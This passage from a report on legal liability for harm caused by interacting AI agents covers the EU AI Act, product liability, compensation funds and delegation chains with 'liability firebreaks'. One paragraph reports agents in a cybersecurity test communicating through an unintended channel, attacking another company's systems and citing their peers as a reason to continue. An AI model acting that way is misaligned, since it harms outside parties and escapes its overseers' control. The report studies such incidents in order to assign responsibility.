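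### What the laws leave open about several firms

All three laws work best when a claimant or regulator can point to one company's product or conduct. They are less clear about harm from interactions between several companies' agents when none of the agents malfunctions. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an experiment in which two models generated vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with less than 3% when used separately. The experiment shows that testing each model alone can miss what two of them do together, but it tested deliberate misuse, so it does not show how often such failures happen by accident.

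The Product Liability Directive partly covers harm involving agents from different companies, because a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the product at issue. The company that builds a worker agent should therefore expect vague requests from other companies' agents. But the directive doesn't clearly limit how many unfamiliar combinations a company has to foresee.

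The AI Act's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat linked agents as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. According to Nugteren, this leaves out agents under separate control that cause harm together without sharing such a purpose. The written agreements between providers and suppliers are also better suited to companies that know each other than to agents that hire one another in seconds.

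Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report them to national authorities. Each company sees only its own logs, so no authority receives a full account of an incident. Nugteren proposes joint investigations across companies and identifiers for agents.

The second question is much simpler when one organisation runs all the agents, as an incident from 2026 shows. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a group of OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test. They communicated through an unintended channel and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

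It is hard to say which agent caused the attack, because an agent that joined in might have stopped if it had been alone. Anderson adds that it is still unclear how strong this group influence is. But OpenAI ran all the agents, and it had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for the test and used models with weaker restrictions on hacking, so it could have prevented the attack whichever agent started it. If ten companies had each run a tenth of the agents, no single company could have watched or stopped the whole group.

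Several proposals aim to fill the gap. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests learning from company law, which holds the firm liable as a single legal entity, rather than its individual employees. A group of agents could have a similar legal structure, but somebody would first have to decide which agents belong to the group and whose money it holds. *Operational Agency* (2026) would extend the duty of care to the operator of a platform where agents meet, such as the online market where the orchestrator found its worker.

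*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a shared compensation fund alongside ordinary liability. The US fund for vaccine injuries makes about 60% of its awards through settlements, without finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could quickly pay someone harmed by a team of agents, but it would give companies little reason to be careful unless those with more accidents had to pay more into it.

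### Passing authority and liability along a chain

Tomašev and colleagues propose settling responsibility before the work starts. In their framework, an agent that delegates a task also passes on a limited authority and an obligation to answer for the result. The main steps are:

1. The delegating agent splits the task until somebody can verify each part precisely, for instance with an automated test. It does not delegate a part that nobody can check.
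2. The two sides agree on the role, the budget, the permitted actions, the check and the consequences of failure.
3. The worker receives only the permissions its part requires. If it delegates further, it can pass on only some of those.
4. Each agent verifies the work it ordered. If A hires B and B hires C, then B checks C's work, and A checks both B's work and the signed evidence that B checked C's.
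5. If C's mistake causes a loss, A holds B liable under their agreement, and B seeks compensation from C under theirs. B cannot excuse itself by blaming C.

Long chains also have "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

Under these rules, the orchestrator could not have delegated "remove duplicate contacts", because nobody can check the result without a definition of a duplicate. It could have split the job into three steps that a program can check: listing every pair of records with the same name and number, copying the listed records to an archive, and deleting one record from each pair. Because the deletion is permanent, a firebreak before the last step would have required either the orchestrator's side to accept the risk or the firm to approve the actual list of pairs.

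This would probably have saved the numbers, but Tomašev and colleagues propose a design without testing it in an experiment. Splitting a task further also creates more boundaries, each with a contract that somebody can get wrong, and correct parts can still combine into a wrong whole. Some work has no precise test, however small the pieces. The paper's example is designing a compelling logo, which a person has to judge.

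The chain of claims can also fail if B goes bankrupt. A has no contract with C, so A may recover nothing even though C made the mistake and could pay. The Product Liability Directive avoids this for private customers by letting them claim directly from any company liable under it.

### The cost of checking

Negotiating, monitoring and verifying all take time and computation, so Tomašev and colleagues exempt short, low-risk tasks from the full procedure. They also warn that users who can't afford thorough checks could be less safe, and that competition may lead agents to skip checks that take a lot of time or computation. They propose minimum checks that nobody can bypass for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data.

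Liability affects whether a company has a financial reason to pay for even a worthwhile check. Suppose an archive and a test add €4 to a cleaning job and prevent €16 of losses on average. A company gains from adding them only if it bears more than a quarter of those losses. The worker agent's builder saves money by omitting the archive if it can leave the whole loss to the address-book firm.

### Can a machine be responsible?

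The strongest objection to passing responsibility between AI agents is that agents cannot hold responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an AI agent cannot owe a duty, so someone else, such as the deployer, must owe it. When Tomašev and colleagues call agents accountable for the tasks they accept, that can only be shorthand for an arrangement between the people and companies behind those agents.

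The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the opposite worry with the idea of a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns to behave in ways its makers could neither predict nor control, it may be unfair to blame them, which would leave nobody to blame. This is a serious problem for moral blame and punishment, but a smaller one for compensation, because a manufacturer can owe money for a defective product without being to blame.

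Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put down a deposit before starting work, and that each agent has a public record of its past performance. A deposit can compensate a customer, but the money comes from the agent's owner. A bad record discourages carelessness only if it stays attached to the owner, who could otherwise restart the same agent under a new name.
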